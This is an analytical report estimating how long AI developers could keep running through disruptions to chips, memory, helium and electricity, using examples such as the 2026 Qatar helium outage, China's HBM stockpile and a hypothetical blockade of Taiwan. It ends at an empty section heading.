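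Ford bought parts from 1,400 companies at about 4,400 sites. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit one of its suppliers' suppliers and stopped worldwide production of one of its most profitable lines. Estimating the likelihood of each kind of disaster at each site would have taken two or three years, and the estimates would have been out of date by then. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, instead removed one site at a time from a computer model, regardless of what might have stopped it, and calculated how many cars Ford would lose if it responded as well as possible.

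Of the 4,534 sites in the study, 2,773 could stop without costing Ford anything, while stoppages at 408 others would do very serious damage. The published data are disguised. Many suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week. Some of the worst exposures came from cheap parts that managers had not been watching.

Recovery times were the less reliable half of the data because they often came from the suppliers. Suppliers know that a manufacturer will not accept a long recovery time, so they tend to promise a short one, as Simchi-Levi explains in The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain*. The manufacturer can use its time to survive to decide which promises to check. A 30% error in a ten-week recovery time hardly matters if the manufacturer can last 50 weeks, but it matters a great deal if it can last only a few days.

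### Who could replace a stopped supplier

For AI chips, a planner has to ask the same questions about high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging, servers and the logic chips that do the arithmetic.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of several of these markets using the index that American competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce that score.

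| Market | Score | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |

One company's share of about 90% accounts for the whole packaging score. TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips is also about 90%, so that market would score at least as high.

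The score measures how much supply one stoppage could remove, but not how long that supply would be lost. A monopolist that can repair its factory in two weeks is less dangerous than one of three suppliers that would need two years. The score also doesn't account for whether the remaining companies have spare capacity, and in 2026 they have very little.

TSMC's first logic-chip factory in Arizona is working, and the company plans five more there. But CNAS reported in May that customers had booked all the output of the fourth factory before construction began. They had also booked TSMC's 2-nanometre lines through 2028. A customer whose usual factory stopped would therefore find no spare production line elsewhere, and a new factory takes two to four years to build.

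Three companies make nearly all HBM. If one stopped, the other two would remain, but they already sell everything they can make. The chief executive of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Packaging has become easier to get since 2023, though limited supply was reportedly why analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. Server assembly is the easiest stage to replace, since many companies do it and a new assembly line doesn't need a chip factory's ultra-clean rooms.

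### Why a stoppage arrives late

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, has estimated that processing an advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks, and that packaging and testing take about six more. If a factory stops, AI chips already past its stage of production can still reach developers.

Suppose wafer processing takes 16 weeks, packaging six, server assembly four, and shipping and installation another four:

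| What stops | Goods that still arrive | Deliveries continue for |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of blank wafers | All wafers already in the factory, and everything after them | 30 weeks |
| The whole wafer factory | Wafers that have already left it | 14 weeks |
| The packaging plant | Chips that have already left it | 8 weeks |
| Server assembly | Finished servers | 4 weeks |

Stocks held between the stages add to these times. TSMC reported 74 days of inventory in its *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), but adding all 74 days to the table would overstate how long supplies would last. Such figures normally include raw materials and half-finished wafers, which Nvidia cannot use if the factory cannot finish them.

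The same delay applies when production restarts. If the wafer factory in the example stops for 20 weeks and its half-finished wafers survive, developers receive nothing between weeks 14 and 34. If the wafers are ruined, the factory has to start again with blank ones, and the first new chips start work in week 50, so the 20-week stoppage causes a 36-week gap in deliveries. In that case, a supplier that counts its recovery time only up to the date its machines restart leaves out the 30 weeks before new chips start work.

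### The helium runways of 2026

The war with Iran disrupted the supply of helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers, carry other gases and find leaks. Iranian strikes hit Qatar's Ras Laffan complex, which stopped producing on 2 March 2026. It had supplied about 30% of the world's helium, a by-product of natural gas. According to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*, 40% to 50% of the machines in the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor's factory use helium, and production would stop without it.

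Consultants, officials and newspapers soon published estimates of how long chipmakers had. The two-week figure appeared in Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Its later article, *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, gave both six weeks and several months. TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) cited Taiwanese reports that TSMC had over two months of stock. *Helium Crisis Fear?*, a Reuters story in Deccan Herald, gave the figures for South Korea.

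| Published runway | Who gave it | What it measured | Date, counting from 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Phil Kornbluth, helium consultant | Length of outage after which gas distributors might have to move equipment | 16 March |
| Six weeks | Richard Brook, helium consultant | How much helium chipmakers can store | 13 April |
| Over two months | Taiwanese press | TSMC's stock | After 2 May |
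| Several months | Arisa Liu, think-tank director | TSMC's stock | None given |
| Until at least June | South Korean official and a helium supplier's employee | South Korea's stock | June or later |
| Four to six months | The same employee | Stocks at Samsung and SK Hynix | July to September |

Kornbluth warned that after about two weeks, distributors might have to relocate their refrigerated containers and approve new suppliers, which could take months even if Qatar restarted. The two-week figure was therefore about recovery time, not how long stocks would last, although the headline made it sound as if factories would run out of supplies by then.

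Six weeks is also easy to misread, because similar figures described three different things. Brook used six weeks for chipmakers' helium storage. Kornbluth used it for the earliest Qatar might resume some production, and called even that "highly unlikely". Liquid helium also keeps for only about 45 days in its shipping containers before it warms and escapes. The first two figures did not mean that stocks would last just until Qatar resumed production, because Brook's was a typical limit on storage and Kornbluth's was a best case that did not happen.

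The South Korean official was answering a question about the first half of the year, so "until at least June" is a minimum. The Stack's *China's chipmakers are reportedly in triage mode* gave a gloomier estimate for China, where some chipmakers were reportedly deciding which production lines to prioritise and might run low by the end of April, but the article described reports of stock levels as rumour and speculation.

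### Chip output after the runways ended

Every date in the table has passed and Qatar's exports are still far below normal, but the big chipmakers have kept producing. In May, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production after ten weeks. At the end of July, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruption, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026). In November, a chemistry professor interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company closing a plant.

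Sales figures are consistent with this. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) shows that the company's revenue was higher than a year earlier in every month from January to August, and that August's was 24% above March's. The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026) reports that South Korea's chip exports reached a record $63 billion in November, up 265% from a year earlier.

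Export values exaggerate the growth in production, though. Memory makers are earning more for the same quantity of chips, according to the South Korean news report *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026). The contract price of one common memory chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November. The export figures do not show how many wafers the factories made, or how many more they might have made with plenty of helium. But exports could hardly have set a record if a helium shortage had shut the factories.

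### Recycling, other sellers and hidden stocks

Recycling can greatly extend how long a stockpile lasts. TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson. Suppose a factory uses 100 units a week, recovers 85 and holds 600 in store. It needs only 15 new units a week, so the stock lasts 40 weeks, rather than the six weeks you get by dividing the stock by total use. An analyst has to find out whether a published figure was calculated from total use or from purchases, because purchases already reflect recycling.

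Recycling helped South Korea less. Samsung had installed its recycling system on only some production lines, and extending it to all of them would cut helium use by about 19%, according to TrendForce. That would make a stock last 23% longer. The Korea Herald's *Iran tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks* quotes an industry official who said recycling could cover only about 20% of demand.

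Other sellers mattered more. South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. If the other sellers had merely kept up their usual deliveries, a stock of four to six months would have lasted six to nine months, or until early December at the latest. The factories are still running, so they have probably bought more elsewhere. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July the United States was the largest helium supplier to all three of Asia's big chipmaking economies outside China. CBS News reported in October that American helium exports had risen 70% since the war began.

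How long Taiwan's helium would last without Qatar depends on which import figure is right. TrendForce cited a report that about 30% of the island's helium came from Qatar, while Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, put Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88%. If the other sellers kept delivering, a two-month stock would last almost seven months at the lower share and ten weeks at the higher. "Rare gases" include more than helium, which may explain part of the difference. TSMC may also buy from different countries than the rest of the island.

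Chipmakers could get extra helium because they could pay for it. *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Moody's figures that put world supply in 2025 at about 184 million cubic metres and demand at 170 million. Without Qatar's 63 million, about 121 million remained. Chipmakers use a fifth to a quarter of all helium, or 34 to 43 million a year, so the rest of the world still produced about three times what chipmakers needed.

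Helium spot prices had tripled by October, but helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected the shortage to reduce its profit margin by only about half a percentage point. In Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's says that chip companies can outbid nearly all other helium users. This fits Akimitsu's argument that a scarce input threatens production much more when it is unavailable at any price than when it is just expensive.

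Other helium users went short. A University of Chicago laboratory that develops cancer drugs was offered half as much helium as the year before and had to decide which machines to give up. Polar Semiconductor, a much smaller company than TSMC, told CBS News that one of its three suppliers had begun rationing its helium. A runway calculated for the whole world would not have shown these shortages, because they fell on the users who could pay least.

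Finally, there was more helium in storage than most early estimates allowed for. The gas company Linde opened a salt cavern in Texas in 2025 that can hold more than 85 million cubic metres, about two years of the chip industry's use, but Linde had no obligation to say how full it was. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors in April that the company had safety stock, according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026), but gave no amount.

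Correct predictions of little disruption included Hutcheson's in March and Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026). Hutcheson's prediction was based on how quickly chipmakers find new supplies, which counting containers would not have shown.

Other inputs may still be at risk. Chipmakers use bromine in etching, and South Korea buys about 90% of its bromine from Israel. Because bromine is toxic, companies rarely keep more than a six-month supply. A chipmaker that ran out would have to stop production even if it had years of helium.

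### When has Qatar recovered?

Estimates of how long Qatar will need to recover range from a day to five years. The longest estimates include repair time. QatarEnergy said the attacks had damaged 17% of its capacity to export liquefied natural gas and that full recovery would take three to five years. Kornbluth told Marketplace in October, in *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026), that the shortage would probably end "tomorrow" if the Strait of Hormuz opened.

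They can both be roughly right, because the helium market can recover long before Ras Laffan does. QatarEnergy has announced a lasting 14% cut in its helium exports, or about 9 million cubic metres a year. With the strait open and only that much missing, the world would have about 175 million cubic metres a year, slightly more than it used in 2025. The market still would not recover "tomorrow", since the plant has to restart and containers have to travel. Moody's warned in April that production would not resume immediately even if the fighting eased.

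A planner estimating the gap should use the date when a supplier will deliver enough, which may be well before it returns to full output. But other suppliers can also cut deliveries in the meantime. Russia restricted helium exports in April to protect its own users, according to La Nación's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*, and China imposed a temporary export ban. The United States released oil from a government reserve but could not do the same with helium, because it had sold the last of its helium reserve in 2024.

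### China's stockpile of foreign memory

The loss of helium surprised chipmakers, but Chinese companies saw the loss of foreign HBM coming. In December 2024, the United States banned its sale to China, and Chinese buyers had been stocking up beforehand. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had collected 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip at the time, needs eight stacks:

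13 million stacks ÷ 8 per chip = about 1.6 million chips

Each 910C has about 0.8 times the peak speed of an H100, so the whole stockpile could support roughly 1.3 million H100e, or about three quarters of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

Huawei also had a stock of logic chips. CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of them for Huawei through other companies, in breach of American export controls. Each 910C contains two, so these were enough for about a million 910Cs. Huawei would therefore run out of TSMC chips before it ran out of memory, with five million stacks left. To use those, it would need another 1.25 million logic chips from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

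At 100,000 finished chips a month, 13 million memory stacks would last 16 months, or eight months at 200,000. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis compared the stock with Huawei's production plans and expected the memory to run out around the end of the year. It thought CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, might produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 more 910Cs.

Outsiders cannot easily check that date, because Huawei does not publish its inventory. CNAS still described China as severely short of chips in May 2026, but either exhausted memory stocks or a shortage of advanced logic chips could explain that. The starting figure is also uncertain, because it combines trade estimates with assumptions about who bought what.

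Chinese companies also had ways to make the stock last longer. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its next AI chips would use HBM of its own design. Importing finished chips could also help, since Nvidia's H200 comes with its memory attached, but that source proved unreliable. When uncertainty over the rules stalled H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia reassigned the factory capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American customers had already ordered.

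The HBM estimate was more careful than most estimates of how long helium would last because it stated the stock, the amount each chip needs and the planned rate of production. But like them, it assumed that the buyer would find no new source, and buyers who expect to run out have a strong reason to look for one.

### A blockade of Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced logic chips and packages most AI chips, so losing it would cut both stages of production at once. The island also imports nearly all its fuel, and it generates almost half of its electricity from gas and about a third from coal.

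Taiwan's rules require importers to hold 11 days of gas, rising to 14 days in 2027. Liquefied gas needs very cold tanks, so it is much harder to store than coal or oil. CSIS ran 26 wargames of a Chinese blockade for *Lights Out?* (2025) and found that, without new deliveries, gas would run out after about ten days, coal after seven weeks and oil after 20 weeks.

Once its gas ran out, Taiwan could generate only about half its normal electricity, and once its coal ran out too, about a fifth. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the normal supply. In principle, the government could therefore keep TSMC's factories running for months by cutting off other users, including homes, hospitals, water pumps and the companies that supply TSMC. But chip factories also need steady power, because even a short interruption can ruin wafers. Seven weeks is probably a better estimate of TSMC's time to survive than 20.

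Fuel cover shows how long Taiwan could hold out under a complete blockade, but some ships might get through. If a fifth of the usual gas arrived, an 11-day stock would last nearly 14 days, and if Taiwan also halved its gas use, the stock would last 37 days. In the CSIS games, escorted convoys could bring in fuel, but with heavy losses of ships and lives.

The blockade would affect developers sooner than the power cuts would, because chips that cannot leave the island are useless to them even if TSMC's factories keep running. In the example supply chain, developers would still receive only the servers already being assembled or installed outside Taiwan, which amount to eight weeks of deliveries. Factories elsewhere would keep producing, but as recently as 2025, TSMC was sending wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Until there is enough packaging capacity outside Taiwan, some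 of Arizona's output would be held up as well.

### Twenty months or fifteen years

Recovery time depends mostly on whether the factories survive. If a blockade ended after 20 weeks with the factories intact, and TSMC could immediately start processing blank wafers, new chips would reach data centres about 30 weeks later. The wait would probably be longer, because engineers would first have to test thousands of delicate machines that had been without power for months.

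If the factories were destroyed, other companies would have to replace them. The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that rivals would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of processors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

Twenty months seems too short for developers to regain their normal supply. A rival might learn to make equally advanced chips in that time, but building enough new factories would take longer, and the companies that equip them would also have lost suppliers in Taiwan. Fifteen years seems too long unless the war also stopped the trade in chipmaking machines. TSMC's American factories and those of Intel and Samsung would still exist, and AI companies could outbid phone makers for their chips, much as chipmakers outbid laboratories for helium. A few years seems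 more likely, though there has been no comparable loss to check that estimate against.

Existing fleets would keep working throughout. Take the developer from the endurance formula, with 25% headroom, demand that grows fourfold a year and a fleet that has been tripling. Deliveries continue for eight weeks after the blockade begins and then stop completely. The result depends on how fast the developer can make its software more efficient:

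| | No efficiency gains | Threefold gains a year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs short after | 100 days | 13 months |
| Share of demand it can meet after 20 months | 13% | 79% |

In both cases, the developer would still have about 87% of its chips 20 months after the blockade began, if 9% of them failed each year. With threefold gains, it would have to drop about a fifth of its work by then. Without them, it would have to turn away most of the demand, although demand would surely grow more slowly once customers faced higher prices and strict limits.

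A developer that only wanted to serve today's customers could last much longer without new chips. With flat demand, no efficiency gains and no deliveries, failures would take more than two years to use up 25% headroom. The developer could therefore get through a 20-month recovery without dropping any work, but not one that took several years.

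## Electricity: from backup batteries to new power plants

AI developers can serve today's customers for years without new chips, but their existing chips stop at once if they lose electricity. Data centre operators therefore keep several kinds of backup power on site. Batteries take over immediately and last for minutes, while diesel generators can run for hours or days. Some sites also have gas turbines, which can run for as long as gas is delivered.

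*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, IEA, April 2026) reports that operators typically aim to have power for 99.999% to 99.9999% of the year, which allows between 32 seconds and five minutes a year without it. In rich countries, the most reliable grids fail for a few minutes a year and the weakest for five to ten hours, so backup has to cover the difference.

### Minutes on batteries

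The time a battery can power a site is the battery's stored energy divided by the site's load. A site that draws 100 megawatts needs about 17 megawatt-hours of batteries to run for ten minutes, and 2,400 megawatt-hours to run for a day. The load includes cooling as well as chips, because one advanced rack gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

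Ten minutes of battery power is usually enough, since the batteries only have to last until the generators are running. A gas turbine derived from an aircraft engine takes about five minutes to reach full output. If it fails to start the first time, a ten-minute battery leaves time for a second attempt, unlike a five-minute battery.

A battery's rating in megawatts does not show how long it can supply power. The largest data centre to have used on-site generation as its main source of power, in Tennessee, now has a 150-megawatt grid connection and 150 megawatts of backup batteries. (The description fits Colossus 1, the SpaceX site that Anthropic rents.) Those batteries can replace the grid connection for one hour if they store 150 megawatt-hours, or for four hours if they store 600.

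Batteries also smooth out sudden changes in demand. Thousands of chips working on one training run often start and stop together, and Spencer and Singh describe a site whose load jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. No generator can respond that quickly on its own, so a site needs batteries even while its generators are running. A battery that has been smoothing the load may not be fully charged when the grid fails.

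A developer might struggle to buy more batteries during a conflict with China, which has about 99% of the world's factory capacity for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the usual type for this purpose.

### Hours or days on diesel

For a generator, the calculation starts with fuel:

endurance = usable fuel energy × generator efficiency ÷ load

A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy. If a generator turns 40% of that into electricity, each litre yields 4 kilowatt-hours. A 100-megawatt site then burns 25,000 litres an hour:

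| | 100-megawatt site | 1-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel burned per day | 600,000 litres | 6 million litres |
| Diesel needed for 48 hours | 1.2 million litres | 12 million litres |
| Deliveries per day to keep running, at 30,000 litres per tanker | 20 | 200 |
| Time between deliveries | 72 minutes | 7 minutes |

As with oil reserves, an estimate of backup fuel should include only usable fuel. If pumps cannot reach the last 5% of the fuel in the tanks, a nominal 48-hour supply lasts less than 46 hours.

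Ten tankers a day would replace half the fuel the 100-megawatt site burns, so its stored 1.2 million litres would last four days instead of two. With 20 a day, the site could run until a generator broke down.

Those tankers may not come in a regional blackout, because hospitals, water companies and other data centres would turn to the same fuel suppliers. A gigawatt site would also need about 38,000 barrels of diesel a day, which would have been expensive in autumn 2026, when diesel was the scarcest oil product. Diesel therefore suits a 100-megawatt site in a blackout of a few days, but a gigawatt site would need a tanker every seven minutes, which is hard to sustain for long.

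The operator can make the fuel last longer by doing less computing. If it cuts the site's load by 40%, the 48-hour supply lasts 80 hours, provided it switches off unneeded generators so that the rest keep running efficiently.

### As long as the gas flows

A pipeline supplies the fuel for a site with gas turbines, so the site does not need hundreds of tankers. The Tennessee site ran more than 400 megawatts of turbines in 2024 and 2025 while it waited for its grid connection, then reduced the number of turbines.

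Turbines are less reliable than a good grid. A typical one is available for 85% to 95% of the year, after allowing for breakdowns and maintenance. Spencer and Singh calculate that a 1-gigawatt site therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines or more. A simple calculation shows why. If each turbine supplies 100 megawatts, is available 95% of the time and fails independently of the others, the site falls short of a full gigawatt for the following time each year:

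| Number of turbines | Total capacity | Time short of 1 gigawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | 3,500 hours |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | 27 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 GW | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes |
| 17 | 1.7 GW | 20 seconds |

The site needs 16 turbines to meet the 99.999% target and 17 to meet the 99.9999% one. But the turbines do not always fail independently. If one pipeline supplies all 17 and it stops, they all stop, and the site can run only as long as its batteries and stored fuel last. Some turbines can also burn liquid fuel, and the diesel calculation applies again to those.

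The spare turbines make this electricity expensive. At 85% availability, it costs about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. For a gigawatt running all year, the difference is $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion. Developers pay it because idle chips cost far more. Switching off AI systems can cost $20 billion to $30 billion a year per gigawatt, according to Blueconomy's *La fame di energia dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an Italian account of an IEA report for the G7.

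### Enough energy, too little power

Backup power covers the hours when the grid fails, but a growing developer also needs a grid company to connect its new sites. The company may refuse even if its power plants stand idle for much of the year, because grid companies build for the few hours of highest demand, usually on the hottest or coldest days. A company may therefore have enough energy for a new site (the total electricity it uses over a period) but not enough power (the rate at which it draws electricity at one moment).

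If a grid can supply 100 gigawatts and demand averages 53 gigawatts, it could in theory generate another 412 terawatt-hours a year, enough for 47 data centres of 1 gigawatt each. But if demand reaches 100 gigawatts on the hottest afternoon, the grid has no spare power for data centres at that time.

A data centre that can reduce its demand on that afternoon could connect anyway. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimated how many could do so. It used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions that account for 95% of US peak demand, and added a constant new load to every hour in each region. Whenever the total exceeded the region's highest past demand for that season, the new load was reduced by the excess. For example, if the past peak is 100 gigawatts, existing customers use 97 and the new load is 8, the new load must fall by 5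 gigawatts for that hour.

Norris and colleagues then calculated how large the new load could be if it gave up only a small share of its yearly energy:

| Energy given up | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

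Even the first row exceeds the 65 gigawatts that US data centres would add through 2029 in a forecast cited in the study. Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy equals switching off completely for 22 hours. Spread over 85 hours, that is an average cut of about a quarter, so most of the chips could keep working.

For a developer, this costs far less than waiting. If idling for a year costs $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, losing 0.25% of the year's work costs $50 million to $75 million.

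### What the Duke study left out

Norris and colleagues called their result a first-order estimate. They did not check whether power lines could carry the extra electricity to each site, or how quickly power plants could change their output. Georg Rute, who runs the grid-technology company Gridraven, told Power Magazine that congestion on power lines could easily eliminate most of the potential. But Norris and colleagues' method may also understate the room available, because grids keep reserves above their highest past demand.

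*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) tested this at six possible sites on the actual transmission system of one utility in PJM, the grid that covers much of the eastern United States. Local lines could not always carry enough power to four of the sites, but grid power was still available at those four for more than 99% of the year. A 500-megawatt data centre willing to reduce its demand and pay for new generating capacity could reach full operation three to five years sooner than through the usual process.

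Google paid for that study and reviewed it before publication. The study supports the Duke finding that cuts would be rare, but transmission problems caused cuts lasting 4 to 16 hours, compared with about two hours in the Duke study. To replace 100 megawatts for two hours, a site needs 200 megawatt-hours of batteries. For 16 hours, it needs 1,600 megawatt-hours of batteries or 400,000 litres of diesel.

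The number of data centres that can use the same spare capacity is also limited. *What Data Center Flexibility Really Costs*, by Evolved Energy Research, models California's grid and finds that costs rise as more flexible data centres connect, because each has to supply more of its own power. The first to connect can manage with emergency diesel generators that run for a few hours a year, while later ones need equipment that costs more to build but less to run.

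A second Duke study, by Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing, looked ten years ahead. Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility* reports the study's finding that disconnecting data centres during the most expensive 1% or 2% of peak hours would avoid up to 12 gigawatts of new gas plants. The study's model does not account for cloud customers whose contracts require constant service. Even so, PJM's board has approved a plan that lets new data centres connect sooner if they bring their own generation or accept early cuts to their power.

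The IEA's G7 report estimates that such conditional connections could free much more capacity worldwide, 750 to 900 gigawatts. It also acknowledges that many data-centre operators do not control their customers' computing, so they could not reduce it on request. They would need batteries or generators instead. The IEA puts the yearly cost of idling AI systems at about a hundred times the price of an equivalent battery. At that ratio, a battery that avoided 0.25% of that cost each year would pay for itself in about four years, if it stored enough energy to last through each cut.

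### Turning down AI work

Several companies have tested whether AI chips can reduce their power use on request. The first test, in May 2025, used a cluster of 256 A100s at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports that on two days, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours when local demand peaked. Every job still finished within the limits agreed with its users.

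A London trial in December 2025 put 96 Blackwell Ultra chips through more than 200 simulated grid events. The operators cut demand by up to 40% without interrupting the most important work, and in one test cut it by about 30% within 30 seconds, according to T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026). Some reductions lasted up to ten hours, according to ServerNews' *National Grid и Emerald AI успешно умерили энергетические аппетиты британского ИИ ЦОД*, a Russian report on the trial. Reductions that long would cover many of the transmission problems in the PJM study, though not the longest. In February 2026, CPower (2026), which sells demand-reduction services, announced that servers in another test had used up to 75% less electricity.

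These results show that the control software works, but on a small scale. The Phoenix and London clusters each drew roughly a quarter of a megawatt, about 1/400 of the power of a 100-megawatt site. Companies that sell the technology also took part in the tests. In September, Emerald AI, whose software ran the London trial, formed an alliance with Google and NVIDIA to promote flexible data centres (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*).

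Cutting power use is hardest during a surge. Operators usually do it by slowing or pausing training and other work that can wait, but a developer short of chips will already have stopped much of that work. If it uses the freed chips to serve customers, it cannot also count the paused training as power returned to the grid.

The cuts may also be large enough to cause a shortage. If a developer has headroom of 1.25 and a heatwave forces all its sites to cut power by 30%, its headroom falls to about 0.88, assuming computing falls in proportion to power. If only one of four equal sites has to make that cut, headroom falls only to about 1.16. Spreading data centres across several grids therefore helps, provided the work can move between them.

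### The wait for equipment

Even a flexible data centre needs a building, transformers and a connection. These take years to arrange:

| What the site needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Data-centre building | 18 to 24 months |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | 3 to 7 years in the United States, up to 10 in some places |
| New transmission line | 7 to 10 years |

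The building and transmission figures, and the US range for connections, come from Brancucci and colleagues. The others come from Spencer and Singh.

Developers can wait for all of these at the same time, so the opening date depends on the slowest one. If a building takes 20 months and its transformer takes 30, the building stands empty for ten months, and any chips that have arrived go unused.

Spare chips cannot cover such waits or the time needed to build a chip factory. At fourfold yearly growth, a developer would need a fleet about 1,600 times as large as it needs today to last five years without new capacity, or nearly seven times as large with threefold efficiency gains. Developers therefore have to order power equipment years before they know how much they will need.

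Many companies are doing this at once. American buyers ordered about 54 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2025, a little over 40% of the world total. That implies roughly 130 gigawatts of orders worldwide, but the leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 gigawatts a year. Only about a tenth of the American orders were for turbines to power data centres directly, so AI developers are competing with utilities and factories for turbines. Spencer and Singh also describe companies rushing to order because they fear a shortage, much as chip buyers did after the pandemic.

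Building a private power plant is not necessarily faster than waiting for the grid. The IEA used satellite images to track 50 gigawatts of planned on-site plants. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the share not yet under construction fell from nearly 90% to 75%, but the completed share did not rise. By August, plans for new gas plants linked to US data centres had reached about 180 gigawatts, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the IEA's latest outlook. In April, the IEA expected only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres worldwide by 2030.

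### The data centres planned for 2026

In April, TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* described a Bloomberg forecast that a third to a half of the projects due to open that year would probably be delayed or canceled. The headline made it sound as if this had already happened. Developers had planned 12 to 16 gigawatts, of which only 5 gigawatts were under construction.

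The forecast may have been too optimistic. A data centre normally takes at least 18 months to build, so a large site where construction had not started by April could hardly open by December. If the 5 gigawatts included every project under way, between 58% and 69% of the planned capacity would not be ready by the end of the year.

Some of that capacity may never have been likely to open. Developers announce projects before they have power or permits, and local opposition has stopped some of them. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion. At the $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt that Spencer and Singh give for advanced AI sites, those projects would total 2.0 to 2.5 gigawatts.

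The year's final count is not yet available, but construction clearly continued. In November, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* reported on 93 large AI sites worldwide that the agency tracks by satellite. Their estimated capacity had grown tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September, and should reach about 50 gigawatts when the sites are complete, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). These figures describe what the buildings could support, so some data halls may still have been empty.

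The same outlook puts all the world's data centres, including those that do little AI work, at 120 gigawatts, and projects another 120 gigawatts by 2030. Planned sites in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than those grids supply at their peak, but the IEA does not expect all of them to go ahead. Speculative projects inflate the queues for connections, so if the ratio in TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* counts requests for power, it greatly overstates how much developers will use.

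It is also unclear whether power or chips will limit growth more. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) presents the IEA's findings as evidence that grids are the real bottleneck. But the IEA also lists advanced packaging and memory among the main shortages, and CNAS found in May that chips had become the tighter limit. In April, the IEA cited an estimate that memory makers could supply enough for about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. Adding 120 gigawatts of data centres by the end of 2030 would require about 30 gigawatts a year. The two limits are close, so which one constrains a developer more probably depends on where it builds and which chips it has already ordered.

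### From megawatts to computing

To compare a power limit with a shortage of chips, a planner has to express both in the same unit:

H100e the site can run = IT power × H100e per megawatt

IT power excludes cooling, so a 100-megawatt site that uses 1.25 megawatts for each megawatt of computing has 80 megawatts of IT power. The site can run 55,200 H100e if it is full of H100s (about 690 H100e per megawatt of IT power) or 96,800 if it is full of GB200s (1,210 per megawatt).

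If a developer had only H100s, replacing them all with GB200s would cover about 138 days of fourfold yearly growth, minus the time the replacement took.

But with newer chips, losing a site also means losing more compute. Suppose the developer with 500,000 H100e that needs 400,000 permanently loses a 100-megawatt site. The rest of its fleet could meet demand for 26 days if the site held H100s, but for only two days if it held GB200s.

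## How accurate the estimates can be

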